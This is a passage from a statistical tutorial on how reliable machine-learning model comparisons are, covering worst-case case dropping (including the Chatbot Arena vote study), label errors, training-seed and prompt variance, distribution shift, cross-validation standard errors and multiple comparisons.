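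(The criterion uses the approximate effect of dropping cases. For a plain average, the exact condition has $T_a/(1-a)$ on the right, which is almost the same when $a$ is 1%.)

The tail-shape term can never exceed $\sqrt{a(1-a)}$. To see why, subtract the mean from every difference and divide by the standard deviation, so that the results average 0 and their squares average 1. Let $u$ be the average of the dropped ones and $v$ the average of the rest. Then

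$$au+(1-a)v=0,\qquad au^2+(1-a)v^2\le1.$$

Eliminating $v$ gives $u^2\le(1-a)/a$, and since $T_a=au$, the bound follows.

For a share of 1%, the bound is 0.0995. A distribution reaches it only if the dropped cases all share one difference and the remaining cases all share another. If the differences follow a normal curve, $T_a$ is 0.0266. In a simulation with the Cauchy distribution, which has extremely heavy tails, Broderick and colleagues got 0.0022. Heavy tails lower $T_a$ because they raise the standard deviation in its denominator. They don't make a comparison safer overall, because they also lower the signal-to-noise ratio.

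Statistical significance uses the same ratio with a different threshold. A difference is significant at the 5% level when $\bar d/s_d$ exceeds $1.96/\sqrt n$. This threshold falls towards zero as the test set grows, while $T_a$ settles at a constant. A result is therefore both significant and fragile when

$$\frac{1.96}{\sqrt n}<\frac{\bar d}{s_d}\le T_a.$$

If the per-case differences are normally distributed, dropping 1% of cases can reverse a statistically significant result only once the test set has about 5,400 cases. Larger test sets let researchers detect smaller differences, which are easier to reverse this way. This can happen even when the model is correctly specified and the data are sound.

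Findings of no significant difference can also be fragile, even in large samples. In a trial of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 households, the estimated effect of access to credit on business profits was −4.55 dollars per fortnight, with a standard error of 5.88. When Broderick and colleagues removed one household, the estimate became +0.4. When they removed 15, it became +7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, which is statistically significant.

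### The cases behind the Laplace model's lead

The regression example of Deshpande and colleagues has a known true distribution, so the share can be calculated by integration instead of from a particular test set. Let $\varepsilon=y-x$ be the noise in a case and $m$ the error of the Laplace model's line at that input. With unlimited training data, the Laplace model's lead in log-likelihood on that case is

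$$d=0.529+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}-\frac{|\varepsilon-m|}{0.738}.$$

Where the line has no error, the lead depends only on how far the outcome falls from it:

| Distance of the outcome from the line | Laplace model's lead |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 |
| 1 | −0.33 |
| 2 | −0.18 |
| 3 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.11 |
| 5 | 6.26 |

The Laplace model does better than the normal model very close to the line and far better a long way from it, where the normal curve gives almost no probability. The normal model does better at distances in between.

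Over all 395,000 cases, the mean difference is 0.0294 and the standard deviation is 0.551, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.053. The paired standard error is 0.00088, so the lead is about 34 standard errors. Dropping the 0.78% of cases with the largest differences, or about 3,100 cases, brings the mean to zero. All of them have outcomes more than about 3.1 noise standard deviations from the true line. Dropping 0.85% would give the normal model a significant lead.

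The bound on $T_a$ gives a quick check on this figure. With a ratio of 0.053, no set smaller than 0.28% of the test cases could reverse the result, however the differences are distributed. If the differences were normally distributed, reversing the result would take about 2.2% of the cases. The true figure is lower because the Laplace model's advantage is concentrated in a long tail on one side.

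| Test cases | Standard error | Lead in standard errors | Cases to drop | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0055 | 5 | 78 | 0.78% |
| 395,000 | 0.00088 | 34 | 3,100 | 0.78% |
| 10 million | 0.00017 | 169 | 78,000 | 0.78% |

Removing a random 0.78% of the 395,000 cases would typically change the average difference by less than 0.0001, which is several hundred times too small to matter.

The normal model's lead on squared error is more robust. It is about 70 standard errors on the same test set, and by the same calculation, reversing it would take about 3.6% of the cases.

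The cases that produce the log-likelihood lead are valid observations and not extremely rare. An outcome at least 3.5 from the true line occurs about once in 140 cases under the true distribution, but would occur only once in 2,150 under the normal model. These cases are the clearest evidence in the test set that the noise is not normal, and the Laplace model's better predictions of them should count in its favor.

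### Two votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two chatbots and vote for the better answer. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied worst-case dropping to 57,477 of its votes. The site ranks chatbots with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each one a score $\theta$ and sets the probability that chatbot $i$ beats chatbot $j$ at

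$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}.$$

Huang and colleagues test the top place by comparing the leader with its closest rival. They calculate how much each vote affects the gap between the two scores, remove the votes that add most to the lead, and refit the whole ranking. If the order does not change, they try the next closest rival. On a data set of about 50,000 votes, checking the top place and the top five took under three minutes on a laptop.

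Removing just two votes swapped the top two chatbots, both versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. In each vote, a GPT-4 version had lost to a much weaker chatbot, Vicuna-13b in one and StripedHyena-Nous-7B in the other. Upsets have the most influence because the ranking model gives them a low probability. When the researchers had a later model, GPT-5.1, compare the answers, it picked GPT-4's both times as the one a typical user would prefer.

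The site also publishes a ranking based on 95% bootstrap intervals. A chatbot's rank is one plus the number of rivals whose intervals lie entirely above its own, so several can share first place. Huang and colleagues counted how many votes they had to drop to move a chatbot into or out of first place.

| Votes | Dropped to change the top score | Dropped to change the first-place group |
|---|---|---|
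| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 2 of 57,477 (0.003%) | 29 (0.05%) |
| Chatbot Arena, language model as judge | 9 of 49,938 (0.02%) | 75 (0.15%) |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 (0.09%) | 125 (0.42%) |
| Webdev Arena (building web pages) | 18 of 10,501 (0.17%) | 160 (1.5%) |
| Search Arena (chatbots with web search) | 61 of 24,469 (0.25%) | 25 (0.10%) |
| MT-bench, expert voters | 92 of 3,355 (2.7%) | 92 (2.7%) |

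For Search Arena the second number is lower than the first, because a rival can join the first-place group without overtaking the leader.

The two-vote result is less surprising given how close the top two models were. Huang and colleagues also removed a random 1% of the votes in each of 100 trials, and the leader of Chatbot Arena stayed first in only 77. Removing a random 1% typically changes an estimate by about a tenth of its standard error. For the order to change in 23% of trials, the gap between the top two must have been only about 0.07 standard errors. An ordinary confidence interval for the difference would already have shown that the votes could not reliably rank the two models.

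In every other row of the table, the leader stayed first in all 100 random trials, so those results are better evidence that worst-case dropping adds information beyond random trials. In Webdev Arena, the bootstrap intervals put one model alone in first place, but removing 1.5% of the votes ended its sole lead. Even on Chatbot Arena, the small gap between the top two models only partly explains why the lead is fragile. After Huang and colleagues removed every vote involving the second-placed model, they could change the leader by dropping 38 more votes. After they removed every vote involving the second- to fifth-placed models, it took 63 more, or about 0.1% of the original total.

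MT-bench has the fewest votes in the table and is the hardest to overturn, which fits the criterion, since the number of votes matters less than the signal-to-noise ratio. Huang and colleagues attribute its stability to its 80 carefully written questions and its expert voters, mostly graduate students. But MT-bench also compares only six models, and its leader may have been further ahead of the rest, so the comparison cannot separate these explanations. NBA results suggest that the size of the gap matters, because dropping 17 of 109,892 games changes the top-rated team even though no voters are involved.

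### Wrong labels

Errors in the answer key can affect a comparison much as removing the most damaging cases would. A wrong label can change the gap between two models' scores by twice as much as a missing case. If the question has two possible answers and only A matched the key, correcting the key takes the point from A and gives it to B. For the two classifiers, 16 wrong labels (1.6% of the test set) among the 60 cases that only A got right would mean that B was really ahead.

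Wrong labels scattered at random are much less harmful. If a share $e$ of the labels in a two-class test set are wrong, and the errors are unrelated to the models' predictions, the expected gap in accuracy shrinks by a factor of $1-2e$. With 3% wrong labels, a true gap of 3 points would appear as 2.8. The order of the models changes only if the errors favour one of them.

In 2021 Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, on average, across ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. In the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the estimate was at least 6%. On the images with corrected labels, smaller networks often did better than larger ones, perhaps because the larger ones had learned to reproduce the labellers' mistakes. The researchers calculated that if the share of such images rose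 modestly, the small network ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50.

Wrong labels can also hide a difference. GSM8K is a set of school math problems on which the best language models now make few errors, so mistakes in the answer key account for many of the errors that remain. In 2025 Edward Vendrow and colleagues released GSM8K-Platinum, which corrects or removes the faulty problems. On the original 1,319 problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B each made 45 errors. On the corrected set of about 1,200, Claude made 2 and Llama made 17. Even if the two models never failed on the same problem, the exact p-value for that difference would be 0.0007.

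A single mistake in recording data can change a result. Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, examine measurements of 1,295 saltmarsh sparrows. The slope relating head and leg length is either 0.011 (standard error 0.030) or 0.219 (0.029), depending on whether one bird is included. They suspect that someone entered that bird's two measurements in the wrong columns.

Sometimes the answer key is right but the score depends on how the evaluator asks the question. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) gave 12 language models the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 reasonable set-ups, which differed in the order of the options, the wording of the prompt and the method of extracting the answer. For models next to each other in the ranking, on average 96% of the score gap came from questions that at least one of the two got right in some set-ups and wrong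 in others.

This weakness differs from dependence on a few cases, because most of the questions were unstable. Neighbouring models were practically tied on the questions that both answered consistently, but most pairs had only about 75 to 160 such questions. A true gap of one point would amount to one or two questions, so the tie is weak evidence that the models are equally good.

### Is worst-case dropping too harsh?

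Any true difference fails the worst-case dropping test if it is small enough, however many cases support it. If a model is right half a percentage point more often than its rival, an analyst can reverse the order by dropping slightly more than 0.5% of the cases, all chosen from those that only the better model got right. Real samples do not lose cases so selectively. On this view, the test mostly repeats what the signal-to-noise ratio already shows, that the difference is small compared with its spread.

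Konrad and Kuschnig propose a formal test of whether a set of cases has too much influence on a result. The most influential cases in any sample will look alarming, because the analyst has searched for them, so the test compares them with the most influential cases that ordinary random sampling would produce. For linear regression, they divide the rest of the data into blocks, find the most influential set in each, and fit an extreme-value distribution, the kind that describes maxima. If the suspect set has far more influence than this distribution predicts, they call its influence excessive.

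Some reversals are unremarkable by this standard. In a data set of 20,800 law students, dropping 77 of them changes one coefficient from significantly negative to significantly positive, yet their influence is within the normal range according to the test. The coefficient concerns a group of only 378 students, so the 77 may be a fifth of the students who affect it, although they are only 0.4% of the data set. But in a data set of 506 Boston neighbourhoods, dropping six makes the link between crime and house prices nonsignificant, and their influence is excessive according to the test (p = 0.001).

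The test detects unusual data, but a conclusion can be fragile even when the data are not unusual. In the Laplace example, the conclusion depends on 0.78% of the cases, yet the test should detect nothing unusual because the true distribution produces that share in any large sample.

Broderick and colleagues reply that researchers seldom want to know only about the population they sampled. Giordano, Meager and Broderick (2022), in slides also titled *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, imagine a farmer who measures an average yield of 200 bushels per acre and needs 170 to make a profit. The farmer has made a profit even if a few exceptional acres account for it. But if the farmer wants to recommend the same methods to a distant friend, those acres matter, because the friend may have none like them. Giordano and colleagues add that small parts of a sample often go missing for reasons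 connected with the result, and that an average may summarise a complicated effect. Broderick and colleagues advise treating results that fail the test as less likely to hold in somewhat different populations, but do not advise discarding them. Some of the economic findings they checked survived the removal of 5% or even 10% of the data.

The strength of this reply depends on whether any realistic change would affect the cases in question. In the Laplace example, a common form of data cleaning would. Analysts often discard readings more than three standard deviations from the expected value as probable errors. Suppose someone applies this rule to the 395,000 test cases, using the true line for the expected values, without refitting either model. The rule removes 1.4% of the cases, and the normal model then leads on log-likelihood by 0.008, or about 14 standard errors. Two careful analysts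 could therefore reach opposite conclusions, each with a tiny standard error, because only one of them applied a routine filter. The same would happen if the next batch of data came from an instrument that cannot record extreme values.

Whether the small share is a reason to doubt classifier A's lead over B depends on what the 31 dropped cases have in common. If they have in common only that A got them right and B did not, the share is no reason for doubt, because no ordinary change in the source of the data would remove them all and leave the rest. But if most of them are photographs from one camera, a user with a different camera has good reason to test both classifiers again. An analyst who reports the share should therefore also examine and describe the dropped cases.

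## Variation that the test-set standard error leaves out

Suppose classifier A's developers train it again on the same data with the same code, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. These choices include the network's starting weights and the order of the training cases. The second copy will differ a little from the first and might get 185 or 215 of the 1,000 test cases wrong instead of 200.

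The interval of 1.1 to 4.9 points for A's lead over B does not account for this, because it holds both fitted classifiers fixed. That interval is right for a company about to install this copy of A, but a researcher recommending A's training method needs a wider one, because other people will train their own copies.

Fixing the seed does not always make training repeatable. According to the University of Edinburgh note, even code without random numbers often gives different results on the same data. A graphics processor can schedule parallel calculations differently each time, which changes the rounding errors, and this can affect the results as much as changing the starting weights.

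### Why more test cases cannot replace more training runs

The loss of training run $r$ on test case $i$ has four parts:

$$L_{ri}=\mu+a_r+b_i+c_{ri}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the method's average loss, $a_r$ is how much worse or better copy $r$ is overall, and $b_i$ is how hard case $i$ is for the method. The last part, $c_{ri}$, covers cases that one copy happens to get right and another gets wrong. If the parts vary independently, the average over $R$ runs on the same $n$ cases has variance

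$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar L)=\frac{\sigma_a^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_c^2}{Rn}.$$

A larger test set shrinks the second and third terms but not the first, which equals $\sigma_a^2$ when there is only one run. The test-set standard error leaves out this term, and the analyst cannot estimate it from a single run.

Suppose the true accuracies of A and B each vary from copy to copy with a standard deviation of 1 point. The paired standard error of their difference was 0.94 points, and averaging over $R$ copies of each method adds a variance of $1/R$ per method. If the average gap stays at 3 points, the results are as follows.

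| Runs of each method | Test cases | Standard error | 95% interval for A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.70 | −0.3 to 6.3 |
| 1 | unlimited | 1.41 | 0.2 to 5.8 |
| 5 | 1,000 | at most 1.13 | 0.8 to 5.2 |
| 5 | unlimited | 0.63 | 1.8 to 4.2 |

Five runs of each method on the original 1,000 cases give a more precise comparison than one run of each on an unlimited test set. In practice, the analyst has to estimate the variation between runs from only five per method, so the real intervals would be somewhat wider.

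Repeated runs cannot replace test cases. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that interpret images and video, warns against using the small spread across its three reruns to compare models, because every run used the same test cases.

### How much training runs differ

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) varied one source of randomness at a time on five image, language and biology tasks, training 200 models for each source. Drawing different data caused the most variation, much of it because the test sets were small. Changing the starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance, and the search for good training settings, such as the learning rate, caused about as much as the starting weights. The total variation was about as large as a typical published improvement. In their simulations, comparing a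 single run of each method led to a false claim of improvement about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of the meaningful improvements.

Repeating only part of the process provides less information than the number of runs suggests. If a researcher tunes the settings once and then trains $k$ models with them, the same chance variation in the tuning affects all $k$ results. The models behave like test cases in a single cluster. If their results have a correlation of $\rho$, they never provide more information than $1/\rho$ independent runs, or 3.3 when $\rho$ is 0.3, however many are trained. Bouthillier and colleagues found that models differing only in their starting weights never provided more information than about two repetitions of the whole process. Varying everything except the tuning was equivalent to between 2 and 100 repetitions, depending on the task, and took 21 hours of computing,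 compared with 1,070 for repeating the whole process.

In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten copies of a 7-billion-parameter language model, differing only in their starting weights. They stress that the standard deviation across copies was usually well below the 95% margin from the test set. But that margin is 1.96 standard errors, so it is fairer to divide it by 1.96 before comparing the two. The last row of the table comes from *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* by Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), who fine-tuned a language model (trained it further on a specialised collection of text) to reason in Greek.

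| Test | Questions | Standard deviation across runs | Test-set standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 0.80 points | 1.40 points |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Greek reasoning | 1,000 | 4.4 | 1.7 |

Run-to-run variation matters more for a comparison than the table suggests. Pairing the test cases removes much of the variation due to their difficulty, but it does not remove random variation from training, and both models' training variation contributes to the measured difference.

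When none of their changes improved the score, Kirouane and Petrocheilos spent several weeks building five more collections of training text before they discovered how much the score varied with the seed. They trained one version three times with different seeds and got 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a range of 7.7 points, which was larger than every effect they had been trying to explain. They calculated that detecting the largest of those effects, 6.3 points, with 90% power would take about 11 runs of each version. The calculation is rough because three runs give an imprecise estimate of the standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation is about 2 to 28 points. In all three runs, however, the model reasoned almost entirely in Greek, so the claim that training changed its language does not depend on the seed.

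On a fixed test set, the variance across runs is $\sigma_a^2+\sigma_c^2/n$. Only the first term reflects copies that are truly better or worse, and the second disappears as the test set grows. In experiments on two image collections, Keller Jordan found that the second term explained most of the variation. The networks got different test images right, but their expected accuracy hardly differed. The same could be true of ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag in the table. The second term cannot explain the Greek result, because with 1,000 questions it would contribute a standard deviation of at most about 1.4 points.

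Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned the same speech recognition model with six seeds and measured the ratio between its error rates for the worst-served and best-served accents. Expanding the test set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings made the confidence interval for one run nine times narrower, but the ratio's standard deviation across seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22. On another test set, the six copies' error rates for Black speakers spanned 4.68 points, while the 95% interval from a single run was only 1.76 points wide. Training on about twice as much speech, from more varied recordings, reduced the effect of the seed on most measures.

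Differences that look reliable after one set of runs can disappear after the next. In *The Free-Recipe Limit*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order in which a model learns two mathematical skills affects its final score. The largest of six differences was 0.062 on a scale from 0 to 1, above the 0.054 that they could reliably detect with three runs per version. When they repeated the experiment twice, that difference was +0.010 and −0.015. Two of the six differences changed sign when repeated.

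One method's results can also vary much more between runs than another's. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), AI agents tried to improve a small language model. Over three training seeds, the models that Claude Code produced averaged 70.5% on programming with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, and those from Codex averaged 63.9% with a standard deviation of 6.9 points. The gap of 6.6 points has a standard error of about 4.1, so three runs are too few to establish that Claude Code did better.

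Other differences persist across runs. *MLToolBench* (2026) compares two ways to train an AI agent for machine learning work. Over three seeds, one method succeeded on 68.7% of tasks and the other on 47.9%, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 1.0. The gap is about 31 times its standard error. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) gives intervals across test problems and separately lists the result for each training run. All 15 results support the paper's main conclusion.

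Repeated runs remain uncommon when researchers train language models from the beginning, because each run is expensive. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) cites two recent comparisons of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters that used one run per method. There are cheaper ways to gauge the variation:

- **Use saved copies from the end of one run.** Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained 20 models with different starting weights or data orders. Benchmarks whose scores fluctuated more between the last saved copies of a single model also varied more across separate runs ($R^2$ of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). This helps to identify unreliable benchmarks, but a correlation does not make the two standard deviations equal.
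- **Test several changes in the same set of runs.** *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) trained 16 combinations of design choices twice each. Half of the 32 runs include any given choice, so every run contributes to every comparison. The standard deviation between runs was 0.0036, and the standard error of each effect was only 0.0013. Comparing two versions with two runs each would give a standard error of 0.0036.

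Holding one source of randomness fixed reduces the variation between training runs only slightly. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the standard deviation of the loss over five runs was 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. If the variances of the two sources added, the last figure would be about 0.0105. Changing either source alone seems to be enough to make training take a different path.

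### A contest that requires repeated runs

In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants race to train a small language model to a log loss of 3.28 on eight GPUs. The evaluation group METR (2026) counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

Because of "inter-run variance," the rules reproduced in ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT* require enough training runs to show, at p < 0.01, that the mean loss is 3.28 or lower. All entrants measure loss on the same 10,485,760 tokens, and the target applies only to that text. A claim to have met the target therefore has no test-set sampling error, and all of its uncertainty comes from training.

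*A Physical Response-and-Memory Model for Muon Optimization* (2026) puts the standard deviation between runs at about 0.0013. If we treat that value as known, the average loss of $k$ runs must be below 3.28 by at least $2.33\times0.0013/\sqrt k$. An entry with an average loss of 3.277 needs two runs, one with 3.279 needs ten, and one with 3.2795 needs 37.

Entrants have a reason to finish close to the target loss, because they can trade any spare improvement for a shorter run. In *modded nanoGPT WR*, djdumpling (2026) used a small change in the network to remove 30 training steps, which cut the record by 0.6 seconds to 81.2 seconds. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) found that the median record was 1.2% faster than the one before. With only one run per entry, a lucky seed could be mistaken for an improvement of that size. The organisers waive the test for changes that only speed up the code,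 since these do not affect the model.

### Prompts and other evaluation settings

A language model's score also depends on evaluation settings, such as the wording of the prompt and the method of extracting the answer, which stay fixed when the analyst computes a standard error. *Measured or Real?* (2026) notes that Miller's formulas apply to scores from a single combination of these settings. Shared testing software gives every model the same prompt, but the models might still rank differently under another prompt.

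*Brittlebench* (2026) made small changes to prompts, such as typing errors or extra line breaks, and found that a single change altered the order of six models in 63% of cases. A swap anywhere in the list counts towards that figure, so the chance that a particular pair swaps is lower. If the five pairs of neighbours swapped independently, an 18% chance for each pair would be enough to produce the 63%. An 18% chance is still too high for anyone who has to choose between two neighbours.

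The effect of rewording a prompt varies by task. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested different wordings of the instructions given to a language model that graded other models' answers. When the grader judged whether answers to reading questions were correct, models changed rank in 43.3% of the comparisons between two wordings, and GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third. When the grader scored conversations, the order never changed. Each ranking used 100 samples per task, which is too few to separate similar models reliably even with one wording.

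The format of the questions can matter much more than a reworded prompt. Madaan and colleagues tested models on MMLU's multiple-choice questions in the standard format, where the model chooses a letter, and in another where it rates the text of each possible answer. Their ten small models averaged 25.9% in the standard format, about what guessing would give, and 37.5% in the other. The much larger Llama 3 70B did better in the standard format, with 78.7% against 60.6%. Across 70 fully trained models the two scores correlated at 0.92, so the choice of format matters most for small or partly trained models.

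Answer extraction can also make a change in format look like a change in ability. Kirouane and Petrocheilos asked their model to end with a specific line giving its answer. In the run that scored 68.7%, the model left that line out 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two runs. When the line was missing, their software searched the rest of the text for an answer and may have missed some correct ones.

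A setting that lowers both models' scores equally does not affect the comparison. The variance that matters is in the gap between the models, and it can be estimated by testing both models in several reasonable settings. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) summarises how stable a whole ranking is by averaging the rank correlations between the model rankings from each pair of prompts.

One objection is that nobody uses a model with an average prompt. A company that has already chosen its prompt should test with that one, because variation across other prompts doesn't affect its decision. It is also reasonable to give each model the prompt that suits it best, as long as the same effort goes into finding each one. Public rankings may not meet that condition. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studied a ranking in which developers may specify their own prompts for embedding models, which convert text into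 numbers for tasks such as search. Giving one model its best prompt while the others kept their defaults changed the order.

### When the population changes

In 2019 Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs, Ludwig Schmidt and Vaishaal Shankar built a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 photographs, taken from the same website as the original and selected by following the original procedure as closely as they could. The best network's accuracy fell from 82.9% on the original test set to 72.2% on the new one. The original test set had 50,000 images, which gave a standard error of 0.17 points and a 95% interval of about 82.5% to 83.2%. The fall was 22 times the standard error of the difference, which accounts for sampling error in both test sets.

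The most likely explanation is a small difference in how the two teams selected photographs. Recht and colleagues asked people whether each photograph matched its label and tried to reproduce the original level of agreement. When they kept the photographs with the highest agreement instead, average accuracy was about 2 points above the original rather than 12 below. In 2020 Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that noise in these agreement scores had made the new photographs harder than intended. After they corrected for this noise, 3.6 ± 1.5 of the 11.7 points lost remained unexplained.

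The ranking changed much less than the scores. AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% on the new images, and its gap to the best network grew from 26.4 points to 28.2. Models with similar scores sometimes swapped places. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the order was again similar, and a one-point lead on the old test became about 1.7 points on the new one.

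A change that makes every case harder lowers both models' scores, so it mostly cancels out of the difference between them. When each model is better on a different kind of case, however, the difference depends on the mix of cases. Suppose classifier A is 5 points more accurate than B on photographs taken by day and 5 points less accurate on those taken at night. If 20% of the test photographs were taken at night, A leads by 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3 points. For a user with 60% night photographs, B leads by 1 point. Adding test photographs in the original proportions would make the estimate of A's 3-point lead more precise, but that lead still wouldn't apply to this user.

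The size of a lead can change even when the ranking stays the same. In *MLToolBench*, the better method led by 20.8 points on familiar kinds of task but by only 5.0 on unfamiliar ones. Both leads are significant, but the lead on familiar kinds of task is a poor estimate of the lead on new ones.

In Ginjala and colleagues' study, the six copies had error rates within 0.04 points of one another on recordings like those they were trained on. On Common Voice, a collection of speech from volunteers, the error rates spanned 8.57 points, and the copy that had been best on the familiar recordings was the worst. That reversal means little, because the copies were practically tied on the familiar recordings. But the test on those recordings did not show the large difference that appeared on Common Voice, and a bigger test of the same kind would not have revealed it.

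### Cross-validation

Researchers with small datasets often cannot spare any data for a separate test set. In $K$-fold cross-validation, they divide the data into $K$ equal parts, train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until each part has served as the test set. Each of the $n$ cases then has one loss from a model that did not train on it. These losses are not independent, so dividing their standard deviation by $\sqrt n$ can misstate the standard error of their mean.

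They are not independent. Losses in the same part come from the same fitted model, and the models for different parts share most of their training data. With ten parts, any two training sets have eight ninths of their cases in common. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a loss, $\omega$ the covariance of two losses in the same part, $\gamma$ the covariance of two losses in different parts, and $m=n/K$ the number of cases in a part. The variance of the average is

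$$\frac{\sigma^2+(m-1)\,\omega+(n-m)\,\gamma}{n}.$$

In 2004 Yoshua Bengio and Yves Grandvalet proved that no estimator calculated from these losses is unbiased for this variance under every distribution. Such an estimator would have to combine squares and products of the losses. The expected square of a loss is $\sigma^2+\mu^2$, where $\mu$ is the mean loss, and the expected products are $\omega+\mu^2$ and $\gamma+\mu^2$. To match the formula, the three must have weights of $1/n$, $(m-1)/n$ and $(n-m)/n$. These weights add up to 1, so the estimator's expected value exceeds the variance by $\mu^2$. Subtracting an estimate of $\mu^2$ does not help, because the analyst can calculate it only from the same squares and products, and doing so would change their weights.

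Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio had already proposed an approximate correction for a related method, in which the researcher repeatedly splits the data at random into $n_1$ training cases and $n_2$ test cases. With $J$ splits and a standard deviation of $S$ between their results, the usual standard error is $S/\sqrt J$. They replace it with

$$S\sqrt{\frac1J+\frac{n_2}{n_1}}.$$

Suppose a researcher splits the data 100 times, each time using 90% for training. Method A is more accurate by 0.6 points on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 1.0 point across splits. The usual standard error is 0.1 points, so A seems to lead by six standard errors. The corrected standard error is √(1/100 + 1/9) = 0.35 points, so the lead is 1.7 standard errors, which is not significant. Even with unlimited splits, the corrected standard error would be 0.33 points, because more splits do not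 provide more data. Researchers also apply the correction to ten-fold cross-validation, where it makes the standard error 1.45 times as large. The correction assumes, as a convenient guess, that the correlation between splits equals the share of data used for testing.

Stephen Bates, Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani showed that, for linear regression fitted by least squares, cross-validation estimates the average error of models trained on other data sets from the same population better than it estimates the error of the model fitted to the data at hand. It therefore tests the method more than the fitted model. They also found that the usual 95% confidence intervals can contain the true error much less than 95% of the time. Their remedy, nested cross-validation, runs a second cross-validation inside the first to measure how far the estimates typically are from the true error. Its intervals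 came much closer to 95% coverage in their experiments, but it takes far more computing.

Bengio and Grandvalet's proof does not rule out estimators whose bias disappears in large samples. In 2020 Pierre Bayle, Alexandre Bayle, Lucas Janson and Lester Mackey proved that valid intervals are possible for stable methods, whose predictions change little when one training case changes. Valid intervals are harder to get for comparisons. In 2025 Alexandre Bayle, Janson and Mackey showed that a simple regression method is stable enough for an interval on its own error, but that the guarantee fails for the difference in error between two versions of it.

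### Leave-one-out comparisons of Bayesian models

In leave-one-out cross-validation, each part contains a single case. Statisticians often use it to compare Bayesian models, which average their predictions over all plausible parameter values. They add up the differences in log predictive density,

$$\Delta=\sum_{i=1}^n d_i,\qquad d_i=\ln p_A(y_i\mid y_{-i})-\ln p_B(y_i\mid y_{-i}),$$

where $y_{-i}$ means all the data except case $i$. The usual standard error is $\sqrt n\,s_d$, which is larger than the standard error of an average by a factor of $n$ because $\Delta$ is a sum.

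Tuomas Sivula, Måns Magnusson, Aki Vehtari and a colleague found that this standard error is unreliable when the data set is small, when the models make very similar predictions, or when the models are misspecified and the data contain outliers. A small data set gives too little information about the spread of the differences, and their sum may be far from normally distributed. Outliers can dominate both the sum and its standard error.

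More data do not necessarily help when the predictions are similar. Suppose the outcomes follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Model B correctly fixes the mean at 0, and model A estimates it from the data with a flat prior. Let $z$ be $\sqrt n$ times the average outcome, which follows a standard normal curve whatever the value of $n$. For large $n$:

| Quantity | Approximate value |
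|---|---|
| A's lead according to leave-one-out | $z^2/2-1$ |
| Its standard error | $\lvert z\rvert$ |
| A's true expected lead on $n$ new cases | $-z^2/2$ |

When A's estimated mean happens to be further from 0, A looks better but is actually worse. The 95% interval contains the true value only if $|z|$ is between 0.42 and 2.38, which happens about 66% of the time, whether there are a thousand cases or a million.

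The errors are small in absolute terms, since they are errors in a total over all cases. Vehtari advises users of the loo package to treat a total difference below 4 as too small to matter. For larger differences, the standard error is a reasonable guide if there are at least about 100 cases and neither model fits badly. In the example above, A would appear to lead by more than 4 only about 0.16% of the time.

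## Comparing many models or many metrics at once

Classifier A beat classifier B by 3.2 paired standard errors, with a p-value of 0.0015. That is strong evidence if someone set out to compare these two, but it is weaker if a research group tested 20 classifiers and A and B were the best and worst of them. Even if all 20 were equally good, the highest and lowest scores would be at least 3.2 standard errors apart in about 15% of test sets (assuming the same standard error for every pair). The 95% interval of 1.1 to 4.9 points, which is right for a pair named in advance, is therefore too narrow for a pair picked because its gap was the largest.

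### How false alarms add up

If $m$ independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is $1-0.95^m$. Comparing every pair of $K$ models takes $K(K-1)/2$ tests, so the number of tests grows quickly. But these tests are not independent, because a lucky score for one model widens its lead over several rivals at once. False alarms therefore tend to occur together, and the chance of at least one is lower than the formula gives.

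| Equally good models | Pairs | At least one false alarm, if tests were independent | At least one false alarm, all pairs of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 6 | 26% | 20% |
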